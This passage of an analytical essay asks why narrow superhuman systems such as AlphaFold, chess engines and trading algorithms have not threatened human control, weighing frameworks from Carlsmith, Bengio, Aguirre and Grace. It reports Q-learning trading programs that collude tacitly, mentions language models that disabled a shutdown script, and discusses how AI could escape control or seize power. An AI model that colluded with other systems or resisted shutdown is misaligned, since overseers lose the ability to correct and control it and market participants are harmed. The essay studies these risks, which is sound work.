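Hill and Stein found that laboratories have determined new structures experimentally at almost the same rate since AlphaFold's release. Researchers increasingly use its predictions as starting points for interpreting their experimental data, so AlphaFold seems to have made experiments easier without replacing them. Hill and Stein add that continuing to run as many experiments may not be efficient, since established scientists may prefer to continue the work they trained for.

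The effect on other basic research is larger. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with proteins that didn't. AlphaFold provided much more new information about the second group, and research on that group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the first. In one case, a predicted structure of the little-known protein Tmem81 helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli's team work out how zebrafish sperm recognise eggs. The team had already identified the key protein on the egg, and still had to do experiments to confirm its explanation.

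Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research during the first three years. Their estimates are noisy, and their data miss most of the work that drug companies keep private. Still, the result fits the saquinavir example, in which scientists had to understand what the protein did before chemists could use its structure.

Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold has broadened research or narrowed it. Mohnen and Gans found that full, confident AlphaFold coverage of a protein led to 41 percent more experimental structures for it. But the increase came from proteins that laboratories had already studied, and the number of first structures for new proteins didn't rise. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, however, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release. The two teams may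 have measured novelty differently. In either case, AlphaFold influenced the direction of research only through what scientists chose to do with its predictions.

### The four questions for structure predictors

Predicting protein structures, as AlphaFold does, contributes more to power than winning at chess does. Accurate structures help with many aims, such as developing drugs and industrial enzymes, and possibly with harmful ones too. But only people who can act on the information benefit from it, and because DeepMind published its predictions, no single owner gains much of an advantage from them. A company that kept a far better predictor to itself might gain more.

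AlphaFold automates only one step of scientific research. People still choose the protein, decide whether the prediction is reliable, form a hypothesis, test it and turn the result into something useful. AlphaFold therefore falls short of advanced capability in science by Carlsmith's standard, which requires almost full automation. If the task is defined as structure prediction alone, AlphaFold automates it almost completely for many single proteins, but this narrower task probably does not grant significant power by itself.

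AlphaFold does not plan. It repeatedly refines an estimate of a protein's shape rather than choosing actions, though this process can look like deliberation. For one CASP protein, the network changed its predicted structure several times before settling on the right one. Some systems generate several candidate structures and pick the one with the highest estimated accuracy, which is a simple form of search, but they don't predict the consequences of giving one answer instead of another. Training reduced an error score, and in use the program has no further objective that its output could advance.

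This makes AlphaFold almost the reverse of a chess engine, which plans well but in a domain where success brings little power. Omohundro's argument about the off switch therefore doesn't apply to AlphaFold, even within its own domain.

Biohub describes its 2026 release as a "world model of protein biology", which is reasonable if "world" means only proteins. A scientist, or a general model with access to the predictor, could use it to predict what a mutation would do and plan an experiment around the result. The altered binding sites show that AlphaFold 3 can be unreliable for this kind of question. Its inputs describe molecules and its outputs are atomic positions and confidence scores, so it has no way to represent the scientist using it, the company that owns it or the computer it runs on.

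## Trading algorithms

A trading algorithm is a program that places buy and sell orders in a financial market, usually without a person approving each one. It is the hardest case for the risk threshold because a successful one makes money, which is useful for almost any goal. If superhuman skill at a task that gives power were enough to make a system dangerous, some trading algorithms should already be dangerous.

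### Three kinds of trading algorithm

Most shares trade through an exchange's order book, a list of offers to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a certain price. When a new order arrives, the exchange's computer matches it with the best-priced offer on the other side. If several offers have the same price, the computer matches the oldest first.

Execution algorithms carry out trades that someone else has decided to make. If a pension fund ordered a million shares at once, it would use up the cheapest offers and drive the price up. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) describes how traders split such an order into many small pieces and execute them over several minutes to several days. The algorithm determines when to send each piece. Some execution algorithms forecast the cost of different schedules, while others follow a fixed rule with almost no forecasting.

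High-frequency market makers offer to buy and sell the same stock at the same time. A program that offers to buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.01 earns a cent per share if both trades go through, but it can lose money if the price moves against it between them. It therefore updates its offers constantly and avoids holding many shares for long.

Statistical strategies use patterns in past data to predict prices slightly better than chance. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) quotes Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the fund manager Renaissance Technologies, as saying "We're right 50.75 percent of the time". At that success rate, a $1 bet at even odds gains 1.5 cents on average. After 100 independent bets the expected gain is $1.50, but the typical swing from luck is about $10. After a million, the expected gain is $15,000 and the typical swing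 is only about $1,000. A trader with a very small advantage can therefore be almost certain to profit, but only by finding and placing an enormous number of bets.

| Kind | Data it uses | What it predicts | Orders it sends | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | The client's order, recent prices and trading volume | How much the market can absorb, and at what cost | Small pieces of one large order | The client sets the size, and sometimes a deadline or worst acceptable price |
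| High-frequency market maker | Live order books for many related securities | Prices over the next moments | Offers to buy and sell, with frequent cancellations | The firm caps how much the program may hold |
| Statistical strategy | Years of prices and other data on many securities | Small price movements, often over hours or days | Many small bets across markets | The fund's managers set its capital, borrowing and risk |

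The categories overlap. For example, a statistical strategy may use an execution algorithm to place its orders, and a high-frequency firm may take other traders' offers as well as post its own.

### Races won by microseconds

Trading algorithms are most clearly superhuman in speed. Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago. Funds that track the index are now worth more, but for a moment the order book still contains some market makers' offers to sell them at the old price. Fast traders race to accept these stale offers, and the market makers race to cancel them. Profiting this way is called latency arbitrage. Everyone sees the same price jump, so success depends mostly on speed.

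Ordinary market data include only the winners of these races. Aquilina and colleagues therefore obtained every message traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They found about 537 races a day for the average share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

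The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. But races made up 22 percent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage is worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They extrapolate a long way from one exchange, and they leave out bonds, currencies and other markets.

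Six firms won 82 percent of the races but also accounted for 87 percent of the losses. Being far faster than any human gives a program little advantage over another that is just as fast, so firms spend heavily on microwave links, specialised hardware and space close to the exchanges. The reward for being faster also depends on the exchange's rules. If exchanges collected orders and matched them in frequent batches instead of one at a time, a lead of a few microseconds would rarely matter.

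Programs can also follow thousands of order books at once, which no person can do. It is much less certain that they are superhuman at judging what an investment is worth. That skill is hard to measure because even good judgement produces long runs of losses, and because the most successful funds combine their programs with talented researchers.

### Why profits stop growing with size

A program that reliably beat the market might seem able to accumulate almost unlimited wealth by reinvesting its profits. At 39 percent a year, $10 billion would become about $270 billion in ten years and more than $7 trillion in twenty. The main obstacle is that large trades move prices against the trader. A simplified model of the profit on one trade is:

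profit = aQ − kσQ√(Q/V)

Q is the size of the trade in dollars, and V is the dollar value of a day's trading in that security. The edge, a, is the price movement the trader correctly expects, as a fraction of the price. The daily volatility, σ, is the typical size of the security's price movement in a day, also as a fraction, and k is a constant. The first term is what the trader would earn if its own order had no effect on the price. The second is the cost of that effect, which follows the square-root law, an empirical pattern in which a trade four times as large moves the price about twice as far.

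Suppose that the edge is 10 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), daily volatility is 200 basis points, k is 1 and daily volume is $1 billion. Setting the derivative of the profit to zero gives the best size:

Q = V × (2a / 3kσ)² = $1 billion × (0.002 / 0.06)² ≈ $1.1 million

At that size, the cost is two-thirds of the expected gain, leaving about $370. Larger trades earn less, and those above $2.5 million lose money.

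| Size of trade | Gain before costs | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $250 | $79 | $171 |
| $1.1 million | $1,111 | $741 | $370 |
| $2.5 million | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 |
| $10 million | $10,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |

Even a trader with a thousand times as much capital can't earn more than $370 from this opportunity. Better predictions raise that limit, and doubling the edge multiplies it by eight. A thousand separate opportunities like this every day would bring in about $93 million over 250 trading days, but the trader would have to find them before its competitors did.

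These figures depend on the model's assumptions. The model leaves out fees and rivals, and it applies the full price movement to the whole order, although the first pieces cost less than the last. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimates a constant of 0.69 for Apple shares before correcting for bias. Using that for k raises the best trade to about $2.3 million and the profit to about $780. *Co-impact* (2018) reports that the law holds fairly well for trades between about 0.1 and 10 percent of volume, and the example's best trade, at 0.11 percent, is near the bottom of that range.

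The square-root law has a lot of support. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) used data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange that identified every large order. It found that the law also held for artificial large orders, made by shuffling which trader had placed which trade. This suggests that the cost comes from the mechanics of trading and doesn't depend on other traders guessing what a particular buyer knows. If so, a cleverer program could not avoid the cost just by disguising its reasons for trading.

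### The Medallion fund

Renaissance's Medallion fund is probably the best-known success in statistical trading. According to BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*, it runs dozens of strategies as one system with several million lines of code, and it had annual returns of 39.4, 34 and 39.1 percent in the early 1990s.

Renaissance limited Medallion's size instead of reinvesting all of these returns. Fortune (2024) reports that Jim Simons, the founder of Renaissance, believed that its algorithms would stop working if the fund got too large. He stopped accepting new money from clients in 1993, removed the last outside investors in 2005, and returned profits every year to keep the fund at around $10 billion. This fits the model but doesn't confirm it, because Renaissance keeps its methods secret. Employees also had a selfish reason to exclude outsiders,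 because if only a limited amount of money could earn high returns, they would want it to be their own.

Renaissance also runs larger funds for the public, with much weaker results. In 2020 Medallion gained 76 percent while the public funds had double-digit losses. The funds shared many of the same resources, so the company's skill evidently didn't carry over to every kind of investing.

Latency arbitrage is worth an estimated $5 billion a year, shared among firms, while the Medallion fund's capital is limited to $10 billion. These amounts are enough to make a small number of people extremely rich, but neither case seems to be the start of one program coming to own most of the economy.

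### The Flash Crash of May 2010

Trading programs can also cause harm without pursuing a goal. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same day. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the investigation by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

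At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm that aimed to account for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The algorithm completed the sale in about 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

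High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts but soon tried to sell them. With too few other buyers, they began trading the contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling algorithm sold faster when trading volume was high, although much of that volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The futures price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

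An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover, although the algorithm went on selling for several more minutes. The disruption in individual shares lasted longer. Many firms' programs had paused automatically, leaving so few offers to buy or sell that some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Officials later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60 percent above or below those just before the crash.

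Regulators responded with a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. They introduced it as a trial for the largest US companies and soon extended it to others.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, a fault in one of its programs cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

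The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the program's eight servers but not the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had previously activated the old code. When customers' orders arrived with that setting switched on, the eighth server ran the old code and sent orders to the market continuously, because the code could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled.

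In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. No automatic limit stopped the orders, and the company's monitoring tool relied on someone noticing the problem. While trying to fix it, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those as well.

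The SEC found that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. A five-second automatic pause ended the fall in the futures market, while Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop a program on their own computers. The delay came from poor controls and confusion about what was wrong, not from any resistance by the program.

### Learning traders that collude

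Traders who have the same private information earn more as a group if each trades cautiously on it, because heavy trading quickly reveals the information through the price. But each can gain at the others' expense by trading more, so people usually need an understanding with each other to keep trading cautiously. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether learning programs can do so without one.

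In their main simulations, two programs traded in a market with a price-setting market maker, long-term investors and a source of random orders. In each period, the programs learned an asset's true value and chose one of 15 order sizes. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each action in each situation. A situation consisted of just three numbers: the last price, the last true value and the current true value. With 31 possible prices and 10 possible values, the table had 46,500 entries. After each trade, a program updated one of them:

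new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

At first, the programs chose mostly at random, but later they almost always took the action with the highest estimate. They could not communicate and received no information about who their opponents were.

When there was little random trading, the programs earned about 10 percent more than competing traders would, or about three-quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. To find out what sustained these profits, Dou and colleagues unexpectedly pushed the price. After a very small push, the programs carried on as before. After a larger one, both traded aggressively for about two periods and then cautiously again, which in effect punished a departure from cautious trading even though the programs had never made an agreement.

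When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could no longer detect a rival's heavy trading from the price, but they still traded cautiously. Large trades sometimes lost a lot by chance, so the programs gave them low estimates and rarely tried them again. When an estimate was too high, the program kept repeating the action and corrected the estimate. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity", and call the one that relies on prices to detect a rival's heavy trading "artificial intelligence".

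Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He is right about the everyday meaning of the word, but the dispute is mainly over the label, and other investors get worse prices either way. The label does matter in law, because competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent.

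A stronger reason for caution is that the market was simulated and very simple. The programs needed at least 20 million periods to settle into stable behaviour, which would take more than three years of US trading hours at one period per second. But firms can train programs in simulations first, so slow learning doesn't rule out collusion in real markets. Collusion decreased when more programs competed.

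Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and leave markets with fewer willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Kansas City Federal Reserve's 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, argues that AI agents could learn how people think while people remain unable to predict the agents, which would put central banks at a disadvantage when they try to influence markets. It recommends simpler central bank rules and separate markets that preserve a human fallback. Both warnings are hypothetical, and neither source describes an actual case of collusion.

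### Language models as traders

Language models are general models, but their trading record is relevant because they contain far more information about the world than a Q-learning table does. So far this hasn't made them clearly better at trading. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models in 91 simulated runs covering a rally, a bear market and a crash. None had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that general market movements and common investment styles don't explain. Those two factors accounted for a median of 78 percent of the return. The models' choices did no better than random stocks from the same sectors, and their returns were as high without news headlines as with them.

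Wang also shows that luck can easily look like skill. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, which is a good reason to distrust rankings based on one run per model.

Results with real money are no better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) followed two groups of agents that traded cryptocurrencies and related contracts. The second group, with 500 to 599 agents, lost money overall and did worse than comparable retail traders. Many positions gained at least 3 percent at some point in their first day, but about half of these closed at a loss. A simple mechanical rule for when to sell would have improved the average result. In a separate test on 416 recorded situations, leading models made decisions of about the same quality.

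In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that their system's practice account returned 34.5 percent between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4 percent for a fund tracking the S&P 500. But the account used fixed fallback rules in place of the language models' analysis, so the result provides little evidence about the models' skill. The test also covered less than six months, and the account had larger losses along the way than the fund did.

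In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), the professional traders interviewed expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an interest in that conclusion. A firm with a profitable language-model trader would have good reason to keep it secret, so public tests may understate what the best systems can do.

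### The four questions for trading algorithms

A successful trading algorithm gives its owner power more directly than any game-playing system or structure predictor does, because the owner can spend the profits on anything, from better computers to political campaigns. The size of the opportunity, the number of equally good rivals and the rules of the market limit how much power the owner gains. Evidence from latency arbitrage and the Medallion fund suggests that these limits are tight.

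How much of a task a trading algorithm automates depends on the kind of algorithm. An execution algorithm performs only the last step of an investment decision. Statistical strategies choose their own trades, but Medallion relied on a company of about 300 people, who researched the strategies and kept changing the code. High-frequency programs come closest to automating a whole task, since they compete over microseconds, too fast for a person to take part. If making money through speed counts as a power-granting task, these programs have arguably passed Carlsmith's threshold. The main weaknesses in this argument are that the task gives each program only modest power and that people still supply the capital, the connections and the strategy.

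Most of the algorithms described here don't need to plan. The one in the Flash Crash followed a rule based on trading volume, and Knight's program failed to stop. The colluding programs seemed to threaten and forgive each other but were only looking up numbers in a table, so behavior that looks strategic may not involve planning. An execution algorithm that compares several schedules and picks the cheapest does plan in Carlsmith's sense, though only for one order.

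The world models of trading algorithms cover prices, orders and holdings. An algorithm could learn to build up cash so that it could trade more later, much as a chess engine gathers material. But it would represent cash only as a means of making further trades, not as something that could buy computers, influence or protection from being switched off. The profits go to the owner, and the algorithm can't represent the owner's losses unless someone builds them in. When a faulty program at Knight Capital kept sending orders in 2012, another part of the company's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the program.

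## Which missing property explains the low risk

None of the narrow systems has tried to take power from people. The table compares the four kinds of system on the four test questions.

| Kind of system | Does its task grant power? | Does it automate the whole task? | Does it plan? | Does its world model include people and power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go engines | Hardly any outside the game | Yes | Yes | No, only the board |
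| Agents for video games, poker and Diplomacy | Little, apart from poker winnings | Yes, or nearly | Pluribus and Cicero do, over short periods; unclear for the others | Cicero models people, but only as players |
| Protein structure predictors | Some, for people who can use the results | No, only one step of research | No | No, only molecules |
| Trading algorithms | Yes, though markets limit how much | Depends on the kind; high-frequency programs come closest | Mostly no; some execution algorithms do | No, only prices, orders and holdings |

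Researchers attribute the safety record of narrow superhuman systems to the domains they work in, their lack of goals, the limits of their world models, or their narrow range of abilities. Each explanation suggests a different way to build safe systems. If the danger comes from goals, a system without any could safely know a great deal. A specialist system could safely have goals if the danger comes from breadth instead.

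### The domain

The simplest explanation is that most of these systems are superhuman at tasks that bring little power. Barak and Edelman compare chess engines with calculators in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Until the 1960s, NASA employed people to do the calculations for its space missions. A $10 calculator now outperforms all of them, yet nobody worries that calculators will take over. The essay gives three reasons to find AlphaZero more worrying than a calculator: it needs no human help to win, nobody fully understands how it works, and its training rewards long-term success, so it will sacrifice a queen to win later. AlphaZero is harmless despite having all three properties, which suggests that the domain matters, though it may not be the only thing that does.

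Trading is the obvious counterexample. Money helps with almost any aim, and high-frequency trading programs have arguably passed Carlsmith's threshold, but they have stayed under their owners' control. One could reply that each program earns too little to matter. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) gives a general reason to expect this. An AI system may easily beat humans at a competitive task, but if every side gets better systems, nobody gains more from the contest than before. Grace adds that when a system's earnings go to its owners, the system doesn't gain power of its own by working.

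This explains why no trading program has come to own much of the economy, but not why Knight Capital's faulty program, which built up billions of dollars in unwanted positions, did nothing to keep staff from stopping it. The reason must be something about the program rather than the market.

### Goals and agency

Defenders of "tool AI" think the important question is whether a system has goals. They use "tool" to mean a system that answers questions or makes predictions and leaves decisions to people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) develop this view in detail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, which includes knowledge. They claim that a system needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping control, so removing any one would prevent most such risks.

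By their definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities doesn't qualify, but it would if its training gave one category twice the weight of another. AlphaFold resembles the classifier trained only for accuracy, since its training rewarded correct predictions whatever shape the protein had.

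Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without acting to bring about a preferred result. As a precaution, they would also limit the actions it can take.

AlphaZero shows that having a goal is not enough to make a system dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats it as the archetype of an agent that chooses actions by their consequences, and concludes that agency becomes risky only when combined with other capabilities. Defenders of tool AI can accept this, because they claim only that a system needs goals to be dangerous. On Bengio and colleagues' account, AlphaZero can be safe despite having a goal because it can only move pieces. Their extreme case of missing affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world.

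Knight's program had the opposite combination. It could send orders worth billions, but it had no goal that being stopped would have frustrated.

A more serious difficulty for the tool view is that useful tools may not remain tools. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that real tasks require plans that adapt to changing circumstances, so customers will pay for systems that pursue objectives without constant supervision. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that superhuman performance may not require agency, but expects the most influential systems to be agents. It adds that even a question-answering machine is a limited agent if it interacts with a persistent world, because its answers are actions. Carlsmith also allows that a tool could become an agent, since a forecasting system might do better by planning which data to gather.

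Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask it what to do to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The user and the model together would pursue the goal, even though the model itself had none.

Grace doubts that commercial pressure pushes all the way toward dangerous agents. She describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Many useful systems could stay near the thermostat end. A household robot that followed a huge number of if-then rules might tidy up reliably without looking for new ways to make the house tidier. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

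Her argument is a good reason not to treat full agency as inevitable, but it is weaker for work that rules don't fully cover. A company that wants a system to handle unfamiliar problems is paying for the kind of search that the tidying robot lacks.

### The world model

None of the four kinds of system has a world model that covers power over people, and even Cicero represents people only as players. This would explain why a chess engine doesn't resist being switched off and a trading program doesn't protect its owner from regulators, since neither can plan around something its model leaves out.

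Unlike domain or agency, the explanation fits every case in the table. It also fits the behaviour of language models, some of which have disabled a shutdown script that they could read about and edit. However, those models differ from chess engines in many other ways, including their range of actions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the world model.

Knowledge of power alone doesn't make a system dangerous. An encyclopedia contains a lot of it but has no goal of gaining power. Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to understand even deceptive agents well enough to predict them, and they expect it to be safe because it wouldn't use that understanding to pursue a goal. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness already requires a system to use its knowledge in planning.

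How far ahead a system plans also matters. Grace gives the example of a chess player mainly concerned with winning the current game before the clock runs out. Such a player has no reason to gather resources for improving at chess. Even an engine that could reason about money would have no reason to pursue a plan whose benefits came next week if its goal ended with the current game.

Carlsmith agrees that short-term goals weaken the reasons to seek power, but he sees two problems with relying on them. People will want to automate long-term work, such as running companies. Short-term goals may also be hard to guarantee, because training on tasks with many steps seems likely to produce longer-term goals by default.

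### Breadth of skill and knowledge

Narrow systems can outperform people at playing chess, predicting protein structures or finding cancer in medical images, but Bengio and colleagues think they are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. Developers still build general systems because a network that learns many subjects can reason by analogy between them. Such a network sometimes gains skills that nobody trained it to have, and those skills could also be useful in a dangerous plan.

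Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general system without goals to generate a specialist's training data, leaving out subjects such as persuasion and hacking. The specialist might then be superhuman at its task but unable to escape by itself. They don't consider this completely safe, since a specialist with goals might create a more capable version of itself or collude with other specialists.

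*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) treats breadth as one of three properties that are dangerous together: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to stop companies from building systems that have all three at high levels.

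*Engineering the future*, a later chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives examples that have only one of the properties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the same scheme and adds other examples. The table combines the two lists.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
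| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver | High | Low | High |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges a self-driving car's risk of escaping control to be negligible because the car has little generality. *Keep the Future Human* is more cautious about systems with two of the properties, and expects them to need major efforts to manage. It also warns that a tool such as a chainsaw is not inherently safe, although it is not inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is.

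The scheme can be hard to apply. AlphaGo gets a low rating for autonomy because people can easily control it, although it plays a whole game without help. A table in another chapter of Keep the Future Human, *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, lists chess programs and AlphaFold as narrow AI but puts MuZero with GPT-4 under general-purpose AI. MuZero's learning method works for many games, but each trained copy plays only one. If a program can count as general because of its learning method and narrow because of what each trained copy can do, generality is too vague to serve as a safety threshold by itself.

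Carlsmith is less reassured by narrowness. He warns that a system highly skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, one skilled in science could design a new virus, and one skilled at manipulating people could swing an election. He therefore defined his threshold by tasks that grant power rather than by generality. But he also thinks specialisation helps, because a planner that excelled at one kind of research but was poor at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy would be much less dangerous than a generalist and about as useful for curing cancer.

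Carlsmith's disagreement with Bengio and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because breadth can mean breadth of skill or of knowledge. Carlsmith describes specialists that have few skills but already have strategic awareness, so they understand a good deal about the world. The narrow systems Bengio and colleagues have in mind lack that understanding.

A hacking program that modelled only computer networks might spread widely, as computer viruses do, but it couldn't plan around the people trying to remove it. One that also modelled those people would be much harder to stop, even if it were useless at everything except hacking. It is uncertain whether developers could build a system with such broad knowledge and only one skill, because learning about many subjects tends to produce other skills too.

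### The "Property X" ratings

In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) use the name "Property X" for several of the suspected causes of danger, namely agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning. They think systems become dangerous when both Property X and capability are high. They compare this to power generation, where a country's emissions depend on how much energy it produces and how much carbon each unit releases, so a small coal plant and a large wind farm are both tolerable. They also rated seven systems for Property X.

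| System | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | None or low | No agency or long-term planning; narrow domain |
| Facial recognition | None or low | No agency or planning; might model emotions |
| Tesla's self-driving software | None or low | Short-term planning in a narrow domain; might model other drivers |
| A simulated worm that evolves in an artificial environment | Low | Plans in a restricted domain with very little strategic awareness |
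| ChatGPT | Low to medium | No agency or planning; might model its users |
| Cicero | Medium | Plans strategically in a restricted domain |
| Gato | High | Planning and strategic awareness within each of many domains |

The rating for Gato is the hardest to accept. DeepMind presented Gato in 2022 as a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. It learned mainly by imitating recorded examples, and it was much weaker than the best specialist systems. Its weakness doesn't contradict the rating, because Matteucci and colleagues treat capability separately. But they base the rating on strategic awareness "within each domain of application", a standard AlphaZero would also meet. A system can be aware of what matters in an Atari game without being aware of power over people.

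Gato's high rating seems to come from the number of things it could do. If so, the ratings mix breadth with agency and can't show which one matters. ChatGPT's rating also reflects when it was given, since many language models now work as agents that use tools and carry out long tasks.

Matteucci and colleagues call the ratings subjective and say nobody can yet measure Property X directly. They expect experts to largely agree on how much of it a system has, but do not test this. The ratings are best read as a record of four researchers' concerns in 2023.

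### What harmless systems can't show

A harmless system can show that the properties it has are not enough to make a system dangerous, but not which missing property keeps it safe. AlphaFold has no goals and no model of people, and it can only output a structure. Its safety record would be the same whichever of these limits mattered most.

Counting the possible explanations makes this limit clearer. Take four properties: a power-granting task (D), planning (P), a world model that includes power (W) and breadth (B). Suppose that danger requires some combination of them, and that every system with the full combination is dangerous. The number of possible combinations, from single properties to all four together, is:

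2⁴ − 1 = 15

Chess engines have only P, which rules out P alone. High-frequency traders have only D, if making money through speed counts as a power-granting task, which rules out D alone. An execution algorithm that compares different schedules arguably has both, which rules out P and D together. The twelve remaining combinations all include W or B.

This result somewhat supports the view that a dangerous system needs breadth, a model of power, or both. It doesn't show which, because none of the narrow systems has either. The execution algorithm is also a weak case, since it performs only the last step of an investment decision. If we exclude it, we can't rule out the combination of D and P either. Adding affordances and long-term goals to the list would raise the number of possible combinations to 63.

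The main accounts of dangerous AI therefore all fit the evidence, although they give different reasons for the same system's safety.

| Account | What danger requires | What AlphaZero lacks | What AlphaFold lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness | Advanced capability and strategic awareness | All three |
| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Generality, and perhaps autonomy | Autonomy and generality |
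| Bengio and colleagues | Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence | Affordances and general knowledge | Affordances, goals and general knowledge |

Researchers would need to compare a specialist that understands power with a generalist that doesn't to separate the effect of breadth from the effect of knowing about power. Gato is the closest example of such a generalist, but it was too weak for its harmlessness to prove much. Large language models don't help either, because they have both properties.

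### Whether skill brings power at all

A more sceptical view is that people overestimate how much power any cognitive skill can bring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that superhuman performance alone doesn't establish existential danger, because the consequences depend on how a system's outputs reach the world and whether safeguards work. A fairly limited system that many people rely on may have larger effects than a brilliant one whose outputs nobody acts on.

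Grace makes a related argument from human history. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean because of the knowledge, tools and institutions other people built up. Likewise, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat smarter than the best human might speed up a project like that, but it wouldn't replace the whole workforce.

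People can also use narrow AI, so Barak and Edelman think it misleading to imagine a contest between an AI system and unaided humans. They compare two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Engineers produce work that others can judge on its merits, such as a program or a bridge design. A chief executive's strategy may take years to show results, and it depends on many people whose behaviour is hard to predict. Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help much more with the engineering, because beyond some point even a far better forecaster can't predict events.

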